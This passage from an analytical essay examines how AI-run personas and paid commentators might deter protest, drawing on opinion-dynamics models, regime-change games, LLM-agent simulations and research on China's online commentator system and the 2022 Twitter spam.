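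Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, tested what bots could do to such a spiral in a simulated social network. Every simulated person holds one of two opinions and never changes it. What changes is their confidence, which depends on the neighbours who are speaking:

(neighbours who agree − neighbours who disagree)/(neighbours who agree + neighbours who disagree)

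People's confidence rises when this number is positive and falls when it is negative. They speak only while their confidence exceeds their tendency to censor themselves. If three of Marta's neighbours speak up for her view and one speaks against it, the number is 0.5. Four bots on the other side would bring it to −0.25, and she would begin to lose confidence. Once she stops speaking, her view no longer counts towards her neighbours' numbers, and one of them may fall silent next.

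Ross and colleagues found that in a highly polarised population, bots making up only 2 to 4 percent of the network could be enough to tip the climate of opinion their way in two out of three cases, depending on the bots' position and the network's density. That is far fewer than the dilution model requires. But in an evenly split population, each side should win about half the time without any bots, so the bots only raise their side's chances from about half to two-thirds. When Cabrera and colleagues rebuilt the model without bots, they found that uneven splits made it much harder for the smaller side to keep speaking. A regime that four-fifths of people privately oppose would probably need many more bots than one that half the population supports.

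Cabrera and colleagues used their version to study communities, groups whose members are more connected to each other than to outsiders. When there were many small communities with few links between them, the side that was losing overall was more likely to keep speaking in some of them. Communities with many links between them tended to fall into a single spiral. People can therefore keep voicing opposition in a church congregation or a private chat group after it has vanished from public feeds, as long as the personas stay out.

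### How large a committed minority has to be

Centola, Becker and colleagues looked for tipping points in a 2018 study, *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. The two earned money if they gave the face the same name and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added accomplices who always used a different one.

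In the five groups where accomplices made up less than 25 percent, on average only 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up between 25 and 31 percent, most of the group switched. One group that switched had only one more accomplice than a group that did not. Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25 percent threshold to hold everywhere, and in their model the tipping point rises when people have longer memories. They say the findings might apply to China's paid commentators.

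A minority of 25 percent is one accomplice for every three ordinary participants, or b = 0.33. This is not far from the dilution model's 0.59, but that is probably a coincidence. The accomplices in the experiment had to overturn a habit, while personas working for an incumbent defend one. More importantly, the accomplices were real partners. Participants earned money if they met one and used the new name, so it made sense to follow them. Marta gains nothing by doing what a persona does. A persona will not be in the square on Saturday, on either the protesters' side or the government's, so it can affect her only through what she believes about real people.

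### Simulations with language models

Several newer studies replace the simple rules of earlier simulations with language models. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a similar naming game among groups of AI agents. The committed minority needed to change the group's choice ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model. It also depended on which name the minority promoted, because the agents had developed a preference for some names. Ashery and colleagues do not treat their agents as stand-ins for people, and the wide range in their results is a good reason to avoid doing so.

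Other simulations suggest that a minority of agents can more easily prevent agreement than win people over. When 10 percent of the agents in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) refused to change their position, the group's average view hardly moved, but the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 91 to 17 percent with one model and from 100 percent to none with another. This would suit an incumbent, who only needs Marta to remain unsure of what other people will do. However, the agents were not deciding whether to take a risk together, as potential protesters are.

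*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in an experiment with human participants. Groups of 24 spent 40 rounds describing an abstract shape to randomly chosen partners and trying to match their descriptions. When AI agents made up 12.5 percent of the group, agreement was 8 percent stronger than among humans alone. It was 23 percent weaker with a third of the group AI and 15 percent weaker with half. At 75 percent, agreement recovered, but groups converged on the agents' descriptions and the human participants were less happy with the result. Most of the disruption disappeared when a smaller, less capable model made up a third of the group.

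The agents in that experiment were not trying to disrupt anything, so a team of agents directed to keep people apart might have a larger effect. But nobody had strong feelings about the shape they were describing, and people with political convictions are likely to resist more. Participants were also less willing to adopt a description if they thought their partner was an AI, except in the groups where agents were in the large majority.

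Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated whole influence campaigns on an imitation social network, with 1,000 covert operators among 10,000 citizens. A language model chose the actions of both operators and citizens. The operators reached about half the citizens and moved average views by between 0.13 and 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with matching runs without operators. The largest shift was a fall in trust in public institutions. The researchers wrote the formula for how much each post changes opinions, so the size of these effects partly reflects their assumptions, and they warn against reading the results as estimates of real persuasion.

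It is also unclear whether having many accounts helps. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, exposed groups of 12 AI agents to arguments on platform policy from either one hostile account or four, with each agent seeing hostile posts equally often in both cases. Four accounts had no reliable advantage over one. This counts against the idea that several voices persuade better than one, at least among AI agents. It has little bearing on the dilution model, because the study measured the agents' own opinions and not how many others they thought shared them. The agents also had little chance to notice that there were four accounts, since they saw one hostile post per round in either case.

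None of these simulations gives a number that a government could rely on. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites assessments that language-model agents still behave inconsistently and show biases when simulating societies, and it uses simple explicit rules instead. With such rules, anyone can see which assumption produces the result.

### How much depends on face value

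The dilution model assumes that Marta counts each persona as one citizen and has no other source of information. People may well respond to apparent support. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025) cites a 2014 Pew survey in which social media users were much more likely to voice an opinion if they believed their network agreed with them. However, Cabrera and colleagues cite research showing that what people see online only slightly affects their estimate of public opinion.

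A slight effect would make a great difference. Suppose Marta forms her estimate of turnout partly from her feed and partly from things she can check, such as the street outside the pharmacy, and that the second part is accurate. If the feed has a weight of w, turnout looks like

r × (1 − w × b/(1 + b))

With the thresholds used earlier, personas stall the protest only if they reduce apparent turnout by about 37 percent or more. No number of personas can do that if the feed accounts for less than 37 percent of people's turnout estimates. If it accounts for half, the government needs nearly three personas per citizen, compared with 0.59 when people rely on the feed alone.

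Marta may also learn that some of the accounts are fake, in which case adding more can backfire. *Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) shows this for buyers who know what share of earlier purchases is likely to be fake.

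## What changes when citizens know that voices may be fake

If Marta knew how common personas were, as Poojary and Berry's buyers know how common fake purchases are, dilution would stop working on her. If there were one loyal persona for every citizen, she would double the turnout she sees to get the real turnout. If everyone did the same, people would respond to the real turnout and the cascade would go ahead as if there were no personas.

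Her guess can be fairly rough. If there are b personas per citizen and she guesses g, her estimate is the true turnout multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + b). With the thresholds used earlier, the protest stalls only if people underestimate turnout by about 37 percent or more. If there is actually one persona per citizen, the protest still spreads when people guess slightly more than one persona for every four citizens. Guessing too high hurts the government, because in a city with no personas where everyone believes half the voices are loyal fakes, every protest would seem twice its size.

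Marta's estimate is less accurate when she has to correct for personas. Suppose 20 percent of citizens are protesting and she sees 100 voices. If all the voices are real, her estimate will typically be off by about 4 points. If she knows that nine in ten are personas, she has only about ten real voices, and her estimate will typically be off by about 14 points. She would need to see more than 1,200 voices to be as accurate as she was with 100 real ones.

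She also has to believe that other people make the correction. Suppose everyone in the city makes it but thinks that nobody else does, and all of them must decide before they can see the square. With one persona per citizen, they expect the protest to stall at 8 percent, so only those with thresholds of 8 percent or lower go. That is about 13 percent of the city, although nearly everyone would have gone if they had trusted each other's judgement. An experiment in *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest* (Huang and Cruz, 2022) suggests that this matters in practice, since it found that propaganda can control dissent more effectively through people's perceptions of others than by acting on each person directly.

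### A regime of unknown strength

Nobody publishes the number of personas. If 10 percent of the voices in Marta's feed support the protest, the real figure could be 10 percent with no personas, 20 percent with one opposing persona per citizen, or 40 percent with three. To choose between these, she has to consider how much this government would want to fake. That depends on how secure the government is, which is what she was trying to find out.

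Economists study this problem with a regime-change game, a model in which a regime falls if enough citizens attack it. Attacking means joining a protest meant to topple the government. The regime's strength, θ, is the share of citizens who must attack for it to fall, and each citizen has only an uncertain signal of θ. A citizen who attacks gains 1 if the regime falls and loses c, a number between 0 and 1, either way. A citizen who stays at home gets nothing whether or not the regime falls, so the game leaves out free riding.

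If everyone knew that θ was 50 percent, there would be two possible outcomes. Citizens might all attack because they expected the others to, and the regime would fall, or they might all stay at home because they expected nobody else to attack. Private signals remove this ambiguity. Suppose c is 0.6, so that Marta attacks only if she thinks the regime is at least 60 percent likely to fall, and her signal suggests a strength of 95 percent. She can't expect 95 percent of people to attack, because about half of them probably have higher signals than hers, so she stays at home. People with a signal of 90 percent know that people like Marta will stay at home, so they stay at home too. The same reasoning keeps people with lower and lower signals at home, until it reaches some who have good reason to attack.

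Two conditions determine where it stops. At the cut-off strength, θ*, the share of citizens who attack is exactly θ*. And the citizen with the highest signal that still justifies attacking is undecided, so she thinks the chance of the regime falling is exactly c. If every strength seemed equally likely to her beforehand (economists call this a flat prior) and errors are as likely to be too high as too low, the share who attack at the cut-off equals the chance she gives to the regime surviving, which is 1 − c. Therefore

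θ* = 1 − c

With c at 0.6, regimes fall if their strength is below 40 percent. If the errors in people's signals have a standard deviation of 10 points, citizens attack when their signal is below about 37.5 percent. If the real strength is 30 percent, 77 percent of them attack and the regime falls easily. If it is 50 percent, only about 10 percent attack, and the regime survives even though half the population could have toppled it.

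The size of the errors doesn't appear in the formula, so making everyone's signals noisier without favouring either side leaves the cut-off at 40 percent. But committed opponents do move it. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, add a share of "partisans" who attack regardless of what they see, much like Granovetter's instigators. If 10 percent of citizens are partisans, the cut-off in the example rises from 40 to 46 percent.

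*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a paper on why capitalism survives its crises, uses the same game to compare private and public signals. When everyone sees a precise signal and knows that others see it, a successful attack on regimes above the cut-off becomes possible again. In the example, these regimes have strengths between 40 and 100 percent. Chwe's argument about common knowledge therefore applies here too.

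### Why expecting a lie is not enough

In this game an incumbent can try to look stronger than it is. Suppose personas raise everyone's signal by 10 points, perhaps by praising the loyalty of the police. If citizens take their signals at face value, the cut-off in the example falls from 40 percent to about 32. If they know about the increase, they subtract 10 points and the cut-off stays at 40.

Economist Chris Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013) models citizens who know that the government may be using propaganda to seem stronger than it is, but can't see how much. They can still be misled, because the amount of exaggeration depends on the regime's true strength, which the regime knows and they don't.

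Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, show how this works in a game that includes Edmond's as a special case. "Signal jamming" is their term for the hidden manipulation. When each extra unit of manipulation costs the same, all the regimes in a middle band inflate their apparent strength to the level at the top of the band. If every regime between 35 and 45 percent makes itself look like 45, a citizen whose signal is about 45 may well suspect a disguise. But she doesn't know how much to subtract, because the right correction is 10 points for the weakest of these regimes and 0 for the strongest, and her own signal also contains an error.

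Kyriazis and Lou then ask whether the disguise saves any regime that would otherwise have fallen. The answer depends on how much citizens stand to lose by attacking. When they stand to lose little, the regimes that manipulate are strong enough to survive anyway, and they do it to face a smaller crowd. When the potential loss is moderate, manipulation saves some regimes. When it is very large, no regime manipulates. Personas would therefore matter most where protest is dangerous but can still succeed.

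Marta may learn something about the regime's strength if she discovers the personas. In Lukyanov and Makhmudova's model, where citizens take signals at face value, very strong and very weak regimes spend nothing on propaganda because the outcome is more or less settled. A government that runs personas is therefore probably neither safe nor doomed. Regimes that barely survive also refrain, because they gain almost nothing by surviving. In Kyriazis and Lou's model, even these regimes manipulate when the cost is intermediate, so detecting personas is a sign of possible weakness there, but much less so in Lukyanov and Makhmudova's model.

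### More voices and less reliable ones

One of Edmond's main results is that, for a fixed number of signals, a regime is harder to overthrow when each signal is precise enough, even though better information should help people judge the regime. Precise signals make people agree with each other, so a government that can bias the signals can change many minds at once. In the earlier example, where errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, inflating every signal by one point would change the minds of at most about 4 percent of citizens. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the same inflation can change the minds of about 19 percent. Kyriazis and Lou find that, as signals become perfectly precise, manipulation saves every regime except those that would collapse without a protest.

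In Edmond's model, increasing the number of signals makes the regime easier to overthrow, because citizens learn more in total and the regime has more signals to bias. The exception is when information control has strong economies of scale, so that controlling many sources takes little more effort than controlling a few.

Personas don't fit these categories perfectly, because they add voices, while the regime in Edmond's model biases signals that citizens would receive anyway. Still, his exception seems more likely to apply to personas than to paid commentators. Ten times as many conversations take roughly ten times as many commentators, but an AI system that can run 1,000 personas can probably run 10,000 without ten times the effort. However, personas also make the average voice less reliable, and the regime's advantage in Edmond's model depends on reliable signals. A government would probably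 gain more by placing a few personas in a forum that people trust than by adding so many that nobody trusts it.

The cost of the first unit of manipulation may also matter. In the April 2025 version of Kyriazis and Lou's talk, manipulation always helps some regimes survive if that first unit costs nothing. By July, they listed a similar statement as a conjecture. Once a government has built a persona system, an extra persona may be nearly free, but the first one requires building the system and risks exposure.

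### When praise costs nothing

If any government can fill a feed with fake praise at almost no cost, praise should stop persuading anyone. Suppose Marta thinks her government is equally likely to be popular or unpopular. Without personas, 80 percent of posts about a popular government praise it, compared with 20 percent of posts about an unpopular one. If she reads a random post and it praises the government, her estimate of the chance that the government is popular rises from 50 to 80 percent. If the post is critical, her estimate falls to 20 percent.

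If the unpopular government adds three personas per citizen and all of them praise it, praise makes up 80 percent of the posts about it, the same share as for a popular government. Marta knows that an unpopular government would do this, so she learns nothing from either praise or criticism, and her estimate stays at 50 percent. Without the personas, a critical post would have lowered it to 20 percent. The unpopular government benefits without persuading her of anything. A popular one is worse off, because she no longer believes its real supporters.

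Fake praise can therefore be useful to an incumbent even if it persuades no one. If Marta would stay at home if she had learned nothing, the government only needs to keep her uninformed.

*Creating confusion* (2021), by Edmond and Lu, reaches a similar conclusion with a model of a politician who manipulates information at a cost. Citizens allow for the manipulation, so their beliefs are correct on average but less accurate. Edmond and Lu treat social media as giving people better information while also making manipulation cheaper. If the cost falls far enough, citizens end up worse off despite the better underlying information. In a 2018 working paper, Edmond and Lu add that if the cost falls less than this and citizens coordinate well, the manipulation backfires. The politician would then do better to make himself unable to manipulate information, as Marta's popular government would.

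Confusion about turnout can help protesters as well as the government. In Granovetter's example, where thresholds average 25 percent with a standard deviation of 12 points, the protest settled at about 4 percent. If people misjudge turnout in both directions, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, some cautious people overestimate the crowd and join early. The errors have the same effect as raising the standard deviation of thresholds to 12.5 points, which is enough for nearly everyone to end up protesting. To benefit from confusion, a government would need people to assume the worst when they are unsure, and fear of arrest may well make them do so.

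*A Model of Censorship and Propaganda* assumes that propaganda works only if people believe it, which is harder to achieve when they have outside information. In the model's equilibrium, a government uses censorship and propaganda together only if the citizen was already nearly undecided. Censorship also deprives the government of information, because it relies on the same outside sources to decide whether to repress people or persuade them. Personas may avoid much of this loss, since a government that runs them, unlike its citizens, knows which accounts are its own and can leave them out when it studies public opinion.

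### Who needs the channel more

If the personas end all trust in what strangers write online, an incumbent still has television, the police and an official account that everyone recognises, while people trying to organise a protest may have only the word of strangers. Suppose Marta needs a crowd of 10,000 before she will risk arrest, as in the example based on Jehiel and Leduc's model. If 12,000 people pledge to go and she believes them, she goes. If she suspects a quarter of the pledges are fake, she expects a crowd of 9,000 and stays at home, even if every pledge is real.

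The regime-change game supports the same view. Regimes below the cut-off fall with or without a public signal, but those above it are vulnerable only when people have one. An online call to protest is a public signal if everyone trusts it. If it loses its credibility, regimes above the cut-off become safe again.

Doubt also helps people in power dismiss inconvenient facts. Williamson's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* summarises survey experiments in which more than 15,000 Americans saw reports of real scandals and then a politician's response. Politicians who called a true story misinformation kept more support than those who responded in other ways. An incumbent could use the same tactic against reports of a large march. However, the experiments involved politicians in a democracy, and most participants read about the scandal in text. Film of a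 full square is probably harder to deny.

The opposition can also use the channel to deceive. In Lukyanov and Makhmudova's model, the opposition leader spends money to make the regime look weaker, which helps most when the regime is near collapse and has stopped spending on propaganda. But the leader spends less when people's signals are less precise or when attacking the regime is harder or more dangerous. So a noisy and frightening online environment discourages the opposition's messaging too, at least when citizens take messages at face value.

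Distrust probably hurts challengers more than the regime when a protest depends on strangers. It should hurt people who already know each other, such as the congregation in Leipzig, much less. It also doesn't hide public events. If the government doubles the price of bread, everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows.

### Propaganda as a show of strength

Propaganda may keep citizens at home even if they don't believe it. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang argued that its purpose is often to show that the government is strong enough to impose it. A blog post of the same title compares this to the historian Paul Veyne's account of Trajan's Column in Rome, whose carvings can't be made out from the ground beyond the first two spirals. Veyne thought the column's effect came from its size and presence.

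Huang tested the idea on students at a Chinese university, who all had to take political education courses. Only 8 percent said they had studied for them even somewhat actively. He measured how much propaganda the students had absorbed by how well they remembered the material. Those who remembered more were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it strong and less willing to take part in dissent.

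The blog post doubts that the study identifies the cause, since able students may both remember more and judge the government's strength more accurately. A commenter signing as "HF" replies that Huang compared students of similar academic standing, so the remaining differences in recall came from random and personal reasons. That comparison addresses ability but not caution, and a cautious student may be more likely both to learn the official line and to avoid dissent.

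The argument depends on propaganda being expensive. *The True Purpose of Propaganda*, an essay on Huang's article, compares it to political advertising that publicly wastes money. Suppose looking strong is worth 5 to any government, and a nationwide campaign costs a strong government 2 and a weak one 8. Only the strong government runs it, so citizens who see the campaign can infer that their government is strong. If AI cuts these costs to 0.2 and 0.8, both governments run it, and citizens can no longer tell from the campaign whether their government is strong.

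Personas have a further disadvantage as a show of strength. Huang thought that propaganda may need to be dull so that citizens recognise it as propaganda, whereas a persona is useful only while people mistake it for a citizen. If people see through it, they may conclude that the government has to invent its supporters. Unmasked personas could still frighten people if the government visibly controls the platform. When obvious fakes answer every complaint within a minute and nobody dares to report them, people can tell that someone is reading their posts. A weak government would struggle to imitate this surveillance, even if the fake posts were free to produce.

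In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang tested the effects of crude propaganda. In April 2016 he recruited 598 people in China online and assigned them at random to read nothing or one of three real items: a fawning poem about Xi Jinping with a photograph of a slogan pledging loyalty, an editorial attacking a well-known critic, or a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers had liked the state television's New Year gala. He then asked for their opinions of the country and whether they would protest, using the familiar code phrase "collective walk".

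On average, the propaganda worsened people's opinions of the regime. It also lowered their willingness to protest by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error from about 0.01 to 0.12. The gala report, which was the blandest, didn't significantly change opinions but also seemed to make people less willing to protest. Some participants may only have become more careful about what they admitted. They still criticised the government, but admitting a wish to protest is riskier. The sample was also younger and better educated than the population.

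Huang concludes that hard propaganda can deter dissent in the short term but make the regime more vulnerable if its power later weakens. Talgatova's (2026) research review, *Information Control in Autocracies*, finds no definitive answer on how information control affects public opinion or regime stability in the long term.

Softer propaganda may not prevent the loss of goodwill. In *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, Zhang and Liu studied seven million posts from 96 Chinese state media accounts between 2009 and 2023 and ran two large experiments. State media used far more entertainment over the decade, but this didn't raise engagement or make people more attached to the government. Because the accounts were openly state-run, the findings apply less to a persona that readers take for a neighbour.

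## What paid and organised commentators have done for governments

Local offices of the Chinese Communist Party have run teams of online commentators since at least the mid-2000s. People call them the "50-cent party" because of a rumour that they earn half a yuan per post. Journalists, scholars and other internet users long assumed that the commentators spent their time arguing with the government's critics, as the bus driver and the student in Marta's feed do. But the work was secret, and hardly anyone could tell a commentator's post from a sincere one.

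In December 2014 an anonymous blogger called Xiaolan released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. Commentators had written to the office to claim credit for their posts. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 posts from 2,341 emails. Of these posts, 99.3 percent came from more than 200 government offices, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court. King and colleagues found no evidence that anyone received 50 cents, or any extra pay, and no sign that software wrote the posts.

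### Cheering instead of arguing

King and colleagues sorted posts into five categories. People expected commentators to write two of these, taunts aimed at foreign countries and arguments for the government or against its critics. The other three are factual reports (the motorway will be free over the holiday), uncontroversial praise or suggestions (the new houses are lovely), and cheerleading, which includes patriotic slogans and thanks to revolutionary martyrs.

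None of 200 randomly sampled leaked posts argued or taunted. If even 5 percent of the full set had done so, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about one in 28,000. The commentators might have reported only their cheerful posts to the office, so the researchers also downloaded everything they could from the 498 accounts in the archive that had posted on Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter. They then looked for commentators the leak had missed, first in Zhanggong and then in a random sample of 100 counties.

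| Whose posts | Cheerleading | Factual reports | Praise without argument | Argument or taunts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People whom other users accused of being commentators | 5% | 8% | 22% | 65% |
| Commentators, as reported in the emails | 80% | Very little | 14% | Almost none |
| The same commentators' Weibo accounts | 51% | 20% | 23% | 6% |
| Other suspected commentators in Zhanggong | 57% | 16% | 22% | 4% |
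| Suspected commentators in 100 counties | 64% | 18% | 9% | 8% |

To check whether the suspects were commentators, the researchers posed as ordinary users and sent them private messages, praising a post and asking whether its writer had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for the work. Of those who replied, 59 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of the known commentators from Zhanggong and 19 percent of randomly chosen users. If half the suspects had been ordinary users, only about 38 percent should have said yes. The check is good but not conclusive, because just 6.5 percent of the people they contacted answered.

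### How 43,757 posts became 448 million

King and colleagues estimate that commentators across China wrote about 448 million posts in 2013. They started with the 30,215 leaked posts from one 365-day period. The archive included 202 of the 1,031 suspected accounts they knew of in Zhanggong, so they multiplied by 1,031/202 and got about 154,000 posts, or 0.531 for each internet user in the district. They applied that rate to Jiangxi province, which gave 10.65 million posts, then scaled up from Jiangxi's internet users to China's 618 million to get the national total.

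The estimate of 448 million fake posts depends heavily on one district, Zhanggong, and its arithmetic is inconsistent. King and colleagues assume that Jiangxi has about 20 million internet users when they scale up from Zhanggong to the province, but 14.68 million when they scale up from the province to China. Using either figure for both steps gives about 328 million posts. They also conclude that one in every 178 posts on commercial sites was fake, but this compares the roughly 80 billion posts on those sites with all 448 million fake posts, including those on government websites. They estimate that more than half of the fake posts went to government websites and only 212 million to commercial ones, which gives a ratio of about one in 380.

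At that rate, organised commentary could not have made protesters look scarce by outnumbering them. In the dilution model, personas had to make up about 37 percent of visible voices to stall a protest. Even Zhanggong's largest burst, of more than 18,000 leaked posts, probably fell well short. If the district's internet users posted as often as the national average, they wrote about 104,000 posts a day. If the burst lasted five days and the true number of fake posts was five times the leaked number, as the 1,031 accounts imply, the fake posts would have made up around 15 percent of the total. Many of them would have been on government websites, where dissidents are unlikely to look for people who share their views.

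### What set off the bursts

The eight largest waves of posts contain about 35,000, or four-fifths of the archive. Two of them followed violence in Xinjiang, on the other side of the country. On the day of riots in Shanshan in 2013, the propaganda office sent an email at 5.30 pm that highlighted three popular posts about Xinjiang and called the incident terrorism. By 8 pm it had told the city government that it had created hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic growth and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan. Another 3,500 posts, on subjects including good governance and people's livelihoods, followed a railway explosion in Urumqi in 2014.

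King and colleagues infer that the aim was to draw attention away from events that could bring people onto the streets. The office's instructions to commentators to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events" support this, since officials use "emergency events" for protests and other group unrest. The commentators changed the subject from Shanshan rather than defending the government over it.

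The other six waves are harder to interpret. The largest, about martyrs, came at Qingming, the April festival when families tend graves. King and colleagues point out that Qingming has often been a time of protest, partly because people remember those killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and that officials had ordered extra vigilance. They explain the waves around party meetings similarly. But a propaganda office has an obvious reason to write about martyrs on a day for honouring the dead, even if it fears no protest. The two waves after violence are better evidence of distraction, but they account for only about a tenth of the archive.

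Some of the posts may have been meant mainly for the commentators' superiors. Staff at the sports bureau had to show the propaganda office that they had done their share, and posting a slogan about martyrs was a quick way to do that. Orders from the top also seem to have had an effect. Zhanggong's commentators normally opened about eight new accounts a month, but they opened 156 in February 2014, when Xi told officials to improve their guidance of online opinion.

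### What the censors leave alone

The distraction theory fits what the same researchers had found about censorship. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. They found that posts harshly criticising the state, its leaders and its policies were no more likely to be deleted than others, and that the censors concentrated on posts that might help people act together. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*, posts about the artist Ai Weiwei surged when police arrested him in April 2011, and so did deletions, which King attributed to the risk of protest.

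In a follow-up experiment, the researchers wrote their own posts and submitted them to Chinese sites. Even posts that opposed a protest had a good chance of being censored. This suggests that the government wanted people to stop talking about the protest, whichever side they took. If so, the replies under the post that Marta saw would be a mistake by Chinese standards, because every loyal comment about Saturday reminds readers that something is planned for that day.

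King and colleagues describe two rules that would produce this pattern. The government leaves criticism alone and does not argue with it, partly because the central authorities can learn from complaints which local officials are doing badly. It also stops discussions that could lead to crowds, by deleting them or by distracting people. This theory bears on Kuran's and Chwe's arguments about what citizens know of each other. Chinese citizens may know that others share their grievances, and the government tolerates that, but it tries to keep them from knowing that others are about to act.

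*Dilemma of Criticism*, a later study of Chinese censorship, accepts that much evidence supports this account but argues that it cannot explain every decision by the censors. The rules probably describe a strong tendency that varies across platforms and officials.

### Whether other commentators argue more

The method King and colleagues used to find suspects outside Zhanggong may have favoured cheerleaders. They looked for accounts with ten or fewer followers that had commented on or forwarded posts by a county government. This would catch people whose job is to cheer under official announcements but might miss those who argue with popular bloggers, so the study is stronger evidence that cheerleaders are common across China than that arguers are rare. Zhanggong is also unusual because it was part of the area where Mao Zedong and others set up a communist government in 1931, so martyrs may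 have been a more natural subject there.

King and colleagues acknowledge that the police and the Communist Youth League, the party's organisation for people aged 14 to 28, may work differently. Most of the evidence that commentators argue with other users comes from the League. In Shandong province, it instructed volunteers to "actively refute" mistaken statements online. Experts cited by VOA Learning English describe League members as more aggressive than the commentators in the leaked emails. League members left 40,000 negative comments on the Facebook page of an Australian Olympic swimmer who had called a Chinese rival a drug cheat.

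These accounts rely on instructions and well-known incidents, whereas King and colleagues counted posts. The swimmer's critics were also attacking a foreigner on a foreign site, which doesn't risk keeping a domestic grievance alive. Both could be right if civil servants change the subject at home while young nationalists argue abroad.

The government did little to contradict the findings. After an early draft attracted international attention, the Global Times, a party newspaper, published an editorial defending public opinion guidance and claiming that Chinese society broadly accepted it. King and colleagues read the editorial as tacit confirmation that the commentators existed. Among comments that expressed an opinion, they found that 82 percent on the newspaper's site supported the practice, compared with 30 percent on Weibo. The newspaper's nationalist readers may account for the difference,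 but the commentators may also have contributed, since they post most often on government-run sites.

### Twenty million volunteers

The workforce has grown far beyond the civil servants in the leaked emails. In 2015 the Youth League and the education ministry told universities to recruit "network civilisation volunteers". Global Voices reported a target of at least 20 percent of the League's more than 89 million members. *A Different Kind of Army*, a 2021 analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about two million paid commentators and more than 20 million part-time volunteers. Zhejiang province had 800 commentators in 2012 and more than 500,000 in 2016.

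On one college's list, the average volunteer was 19 years old. Volunteers usually have to write between one and 25 comments a month and earn points that decide whether their team promotes or dismisses them. If all 20 million met these quotas, they would produce between 240 million and six billion comments a year. The true number is unknown, but 448 million now looks more like a low estimate for the whole system than a high one. CSET found that volunteers had also reported at least tens of thousands of accounts for companies to close and had harassed Weibo users into silence. These tactics frighten people as well as distracting them.

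Private companies now supply governments with tools for this work. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, traces their growth to a 2016 directive that made government offices at every level responsible for responding quickly to public anger online. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices now buy monitoring services, and many suppliers also sell systems for managing commentators. One system, Army Dog, lets an administrator assign tasks and talking points, schedule comments and track who has posted. Another app lets people share approved "positive" material about Xinjiang with one click, so the posts come from real people, as in the cyborg propaganda that Kunst and colleagues describe. These companies are adding language models, but Ohlberg finds that most systems still depend on human operators.

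The same industry also works abroad. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how the company banned a group of accounts that posed as Americans to oppose new data centres. The company thinks the operators probably belonged to a private Chinese firm working for a provincial-level government.

### Escort adverts and the protests of November 2022

Twitter was harder for the Chinese government to control, and it mattered to protesters even though China blocks it. On 24 November 2022, a fire killed several people in a block of flats in Urumqi, where residents had been locked in under the country's Covid rules. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Wang Zhi'an, a former state television journalist, argued that demonstrators must have been reading Chinese-language Twitter, because identical slogans appeared in so many places almost at once.

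During the protests in China in November 2022, people who searched Twitter for the Chinese names of major cities found page after page of adverts for escorts. Many suspected a government operation. If it was one, it was pure flooding, since the adverts had nothing to do with politics. NPR's *Twitter bots surfaced during Chinese protests. Who's behind them remains a mystery* (2022) found more than 3,500 accounts that tweeted more than 72 times a day and regularly named China's three largest cities. The number of these accounts peaked on 28 November, at the height of the unrest.

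The peak may have been largely an illusion. As David Thiel explains in Stanford FSI's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias*, platforms take days to remove spam, so the most recent days look the worst. If spammers post 10,000 adverts every day and Twitter eventually deletes half, a search on Monday finds 10,000 from that day but only 5,000 from the Monday before, and spam seems to have doubled.

Thiel tested this by repeating his searches. By 8 December, the peak he had seen on 28 November had shrunk by almost half. A search on 4 December found even more spam, although the protests had largely ended. The adverts had also been common before the fire. He adds that a censor would have done better to flood the protesters' own hashtags than the names of whole cities.

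Semafor's *Twitter's Chinese sex bots may just be sex bots* reported that Alex Stamos, who ran the Stanford Internet Observatory, first thought the spam looked like an intentional attack but was less sure by the end of that week. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, told NPR he would bet that the data included some government accounts, but that they were very hard to separate out. Two years later, DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) found that spam was still burying political posts in Chinese-language searches, and still concluded that the government was probably not running it. The effect on someone looking for news of a protest is the same whoever is responsible, but if the spam is commercial, it isn't evidence of what governments can do on purpose.

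On 30 January 2026 Nikita Bier, head of product at X (formerly Twitter), claimed that the Chinese government fills search results "with porn whenever there is political unrest" so that its citizens cannot find out what is happening. Domino Theory's *X says China floods site with porn to drown out unrest* quotes his post. He put the pool at 5 to 10 million accounts "registered before I locked down signup". Some people have since called these accounts dormant, but Bier did not use that word in the statement.

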